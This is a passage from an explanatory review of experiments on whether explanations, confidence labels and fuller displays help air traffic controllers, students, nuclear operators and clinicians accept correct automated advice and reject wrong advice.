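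| | Pilot with a resolution advisory | Pilot choosing a diversion | En-route controller with a conflict advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 5 seconds | Minutes or longer | Usually minutes, shared with other tasks |
| Aircraft involved | Own aircraft and usually one other | Mainly own aircraft | Every aircraft in the sector that a turn might affect |
| Authority | Must comply, with few exceptions | Crew decides | Controller decides and remains responsible |
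| Procedure | One prescribed manoeuvre | A structured method for comparing options | Several acceptable solutions |

The rule of immediate obedience doesn't apply to conflict advisories. Controllers usually have time for some checking, and a turn that separates two aircraft may bring one of them too close to a third. This conflict with a third aircraft seldom arises with TCAS. In the European radar data, none of the 1,084 encounters involved more than one threatening aircraft.

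The main lesson of Überlingen carries over because it is about who has authority, not how the tool works. If a cockpit assistant suggests one route and a controller's tool suggests another, someone must have decided in advance which takes priority, because better explanations on both screens would not settle that.

Controllers may also have a confidence similar to pilots' confidence in what they see. A controller who has already found a solution might dismiss the tool's warning about an aircraft they have overlooked, much as a pilot might watch the wrong aircraft. This is plausible, but the survey of pilots can't show how common it would be among controllers.

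Experts want to know what a system has taken into account, and this seems to be the finding that transfers best. Procter and colleagues report that controllers in Project Bluebird's sessions judged the agents by whether they had identified the relevant aircraft and planned appropriately for them. Pilots choosing an airport asked which factors lay behind the figures. In both cases, this information could expose an omission, such as traffic at Hanover or an aircraft's new route around a storm, if the operator thinks to look for it.

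Continuous support is harder to transfer to air traffic control. Controllers constantly scan the traffic, and a solution-space diagram could show them limitations before a conflict becomes urgent. But a busy controller handles new conflicts throughout a shift, while a pilot prepares for one rare diversion. Highlights for 15 aircraft could take up the attention they are meant to save, and a misleading one could draw the controller away from a good solution, as the red runways at Berlin may have done for pilots.

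## Do explanations help in other high-consequence work?

Researchers in defence, shipping and medicine have run experiments that are missing for air traffic controllers. They gave people advice that was sometimes wrong and varied how much the display explained it. Explanations often made people more willing to accept correct advice, but seldom helped them reject wrong advice.

### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

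The most informative series of experiments comes from the University of Western Australia. In the 2024 experiment with confidence labels, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 200 missions each. For each mission, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The program was right 75% of the time. After every mission, students learned whether the recommendation and their choice had been right.

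Students had the basic display for half the missions and the fuller display, with bar charts and symbols, for the other half. On the fuller display, they could spot a condition, such as rain, that the program had missed.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
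| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The effect on accepting correct advice was medium to large (0.57 standard deviations for students who saw confidence labels and 0.70 for the others). The effect on *d′* was smaller, at 0.32 and 0.39.

The fuller display led to about four more right decisions per 100 missions. That gain is modest, but the program may not have improved accuracy at all with the basic display. Students chose correctly on about 83% of practice missions without the program and on 82 or 83% of missions with the program and the basic display, though they decided faster with the program.

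The fuller display must have helped students tell right advice from wrong, even though their rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. If they had become more willing to agree but no better at judging the advice, accepting 91% of right advice would have cut that rejection rate to about 63%. But they used the improvement to accept more right advice rather than to catch more errors, whereas a controller would usually want the reverse.

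### Confidence labels

About half of these students saw the advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that advice with the first label was right 90% of the time and advice with the second 60%. Even so, *d′* was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without, and the labels made no overall difference to decision time, workload or trust. The two labels shifted students' willingness to agree in opposite directions, and the shifts cancelled out.

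The students had little to gain from the labels. Even "somewhat" confident advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a student with no opinion should have accepted it. In the signal detection model, someone with a *d′* of 1.98 and the best possible threshold would be right on about 87% of missions without labels, and on about 89% if they adjusted the threshold perfectly to each label.

Confidence information is more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Compared with pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, those who saw its confidence followed wrong advice less often, but many of them rejected all low-confidence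 advice, including the quarter that was right.

Confidence labels may also be more useful to busy people than to the students, who had one task and could check every recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite other experiments in which alarms that indicated how likely a problem was worked better than on-off alarms when people had a second task. A controller with 15 aircraft might similarly use a confidence label to decide which advisory to check first, rather than whether to accept it.

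### Letting users choose how much they see

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether a fuller display works better if people see it only when they want it, since they might then be more likely to read it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a program that was right 80% of the time, students who could choose were no more accurate than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also reported a higher workload than with a fixed display.

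Students' use of the fuller display varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. In the first, the researchers marked some missions as high-risk and cut the students' bonus more for mistakes on them. Students chose the fuller display on 40% of these missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Controllers might respond more strongly to risk, because a collision is much more serious than a smaller bonus.

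Reminding people to check doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with the same kind of task, the software told students whose trust in its advice was poorly calibrated to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller display again improved their decisions, but the reminders did not.

### Avoiding collisions between ships

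An explanation can also come before the work starts, so that it takes no time during a decision. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from another one, with advice from a program called Caskade. It recommended a left or right turn in each of 32 scenarios, and 28 of the recommendations were correct. The rules of navigation favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better. Students learned from the instructions that Caskade's recommendations were based on these rules as well as safety and efficiency.

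The researchers compared the results with those of a 2020 study in which Caskade had ignored the rules. Acceptance of turn recommendations rose from 66% to 72%, and acceptance of left turns from 48% to 61%. Students who know that the program takes the rules into account may be more willing to believe that there is a good reason when a recommendation breaks one.

This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the later study used different students and a version of Caskade that gave different advice, as well as different instructions. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. One passage says the ships passed each other at safer distances than in the earlier study, and another says the distances were equivalent.

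Students in the new study accepted 72% of correct turn recommendations and 68% of incorrect ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart (*d′* is about 0.1). That may still be an improvement, since students in the earlier study accepted 85% of the incorrect ones. But each student in the new study saw only four incorrect recommendations.

In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues randomly gave some of 56 students a percentage showing how confident Caskade was. This had no significant effect on acceptance, safety or trust. Students with the percentages accepted 61% of wrong recommendations and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages were also a poor guide to how often Caskade was right:

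| Difficulty of the scenario | Confidence displayed | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) |

A student who saw 76% could not have known that recommendations labelled 76% were always right. The experiment therefore shows only that a narrow range of slightly misleading percentages doesn't help, and other confidence displays might still work.

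Both experiments also measured trust separately from reliance. Students who reported more trust accepted more advice, but differences in trust accounted for only 20 to 45% of the differences in acceptance (correlations of 0.45 to 0.67). Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to rely on it.

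### Nuclear operators and other professionals

Few such experiments have used professionals. When van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, they found that 12 had used students or other non-experts. They sorted the experiments by what people had to do:

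- When people judged proposals, three experiments found that transparency improved both the acceptance of right ones and the rejection of wrong ones, and one found no effect. Workload did not rise. Decision times went up in some experiments and down in others.
- When people supervised a system and could step in, transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, usually without adding workload.
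- When people only watched, the results were unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

In one of the experiments on proposals, airline pilots acted as ground staff and judged where aircraft should divert. They checked the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the explanation has already answered their questions, but it is dangerous if the explanation merely reassures them.

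The most realistic results come from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, the control-room displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment concerned. Operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and found the task less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the experiment where the system also gave the reasons for equipment failures.

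In the third experiment, automation ran the start-up of the whole plant, and explanations of its activities appeared on separate screens. Operators noticed fewer deviations than without those screens and checked the plant less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators may have struggled to monitor the plant and the automation together. Because the experiment changed both the type of automation and the position of the information, it can't show which mattered more. The result is still a reason to be wary of putting a controller's explanations in a window beside the radar picture.

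### Medicine

Doctors, like controllers, are highly trained and remain responsible for the decision. Medical AI often relies on image recognition, which is hard to explain. A common way to explain its output is to overlay a coloured saliency map on the scan.

The best-known test of whether explanations help when AI advice is faulty is a randomised 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written case histories and chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the same predictions came with image-based explanations that should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

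Even when an AI's advice is good, adding an explanation has not clearly helped much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The difference between the last two results was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of any gain may have come from seeing the scans again.

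In another study from that review, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. They understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations best. These show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Such ratings can't establish whether the explanations would help doctors catch more errors. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias.

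Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
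|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still made errors more than half the time. The experiment measured the effect of bad advice, not of explanations, but it gives reason to doubt that a controller's experience will make up for an unhelpful explanation.

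A newer study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, checked whether people read explanations at all. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons for the AI's dose without telling the doctors. If doctors decide equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanation isn't helping them, and if they also become equally confident with both, the explanation is only persuading them. Ten cases are too few for a firm answer, but the method would be easy to copy in a controllers' simulator.

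### Less overreliance, or just more agreement?

Meta-analyses differ on how much transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as finding a clear benefit to accuracy, but describe that benefit as large in one place and small to medium in another. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people rely more on automation. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

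In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), Haag pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI. The comparison between AI advice with and without explanations included 7,706 participants. People chose between categories, for example whether an online comment was toxic. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, accuracy would improve by 0.9 points.

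Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no advice, so most of that benefit probably came from the advice rather than the explanations.

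Haag's analysis can't measure overreliance, because it counts only the share of decisions that were right. When advice is mostly right, people can raise that share just by agreeing more often. Tatasciore and colleagues separated the tendency to agree from the ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) when they pooled six of their own experiments, including the two from 2025. The fuller display increased both, and people accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. It also made decisions faster, lowered workload and raised trust. All six experiments used the same task or a very similar one, so the finding is dependable for that task but tentative for others.

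### The role of feedback

Explanations may help mainly when people find out afterwards whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing their combined performance with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when people had explanations but no feedback. It did better by 0.30 when they had both, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

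If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 87%, the combination counts as a failure even though the person has improved, so the first figure does not mean that explanations did harm. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and they call for direct experiments.

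The Australian experiments fit the idea, since students received feedback after every mission. In the second 2025 experiment, the fuller display gave no advantage to students who used it for their first 50 missions. In the last 50 missions, *d′* was 0.60 standard deviations higher with the fuller display than with the basic one. Students seem to have needed practice before they could use the extra information.

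Controllers get only part of this feedback. If they accept an advised turn, they see how far apart the aircraft pass. If they reject it and turn the other aircraft, they never see how the advised turn would have worked out, so they can't learn whether they were right to reject it. An instructor could show them by replaying the traffic in a simulator with each turn.

### Why some explanations help more than others

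Haag found no significant difference in effect among explanations that listed the most influential inputs, those that gave similar examples and those that described what would change the answer. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. This is plausible, but it could account for almost any result unless researchers judge the fit before they run the experiment.

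A more specific possibility is that explanations help when they make advice easy to check. With the fuller uncrewed-vehicle display, students could find an omission by comparing symbols with the map. A saliency map shows which areas of a scan most influenced a model's output, but a doctor can agree that an area is important and still not know whether the diagnosis is right. A confidence percentage gives people nothing to check. No experiment has compared these explanations on the same task, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

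For controllers, the nearest equivalent is a display of the routes and speeds that the tool assumed, which would have exposed PRE0405's outdated route.

### How far the results apply to controllers

Suppose controllers responded to 200 advisories, 180 right and 20 wrong, as the students did to recommendations. With the fuller display, they would accept about 164 of the right advisories instead of 155. They would accept between five and six of the wrong ones with either display. The fuller display would make the tool more useful but no safer, unless rejecting right advisories had been causing late manoeuvres.

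Controllers would probably do better than the students in one respect, because they can often find a solution themselves and compare it with the tool's. But they would have less time. The students spent about 11 seconds on each correct decision and had no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which fuller displays did not make up for the harm from time pressure or a second task. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, cites research in which a high mental load made clinicians rely more on the AI's output.

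High reliability may be the largest obstacle to explanations being useful. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display helped students reject wrong advice when the program was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. The students may have stopped examining the explanations closely once they saw that the program was usually right. Tools for controllers will have to be far more reliable than any of these programs, so controllers will have even less reason to read the explanations, including the rare one that could expose an error.
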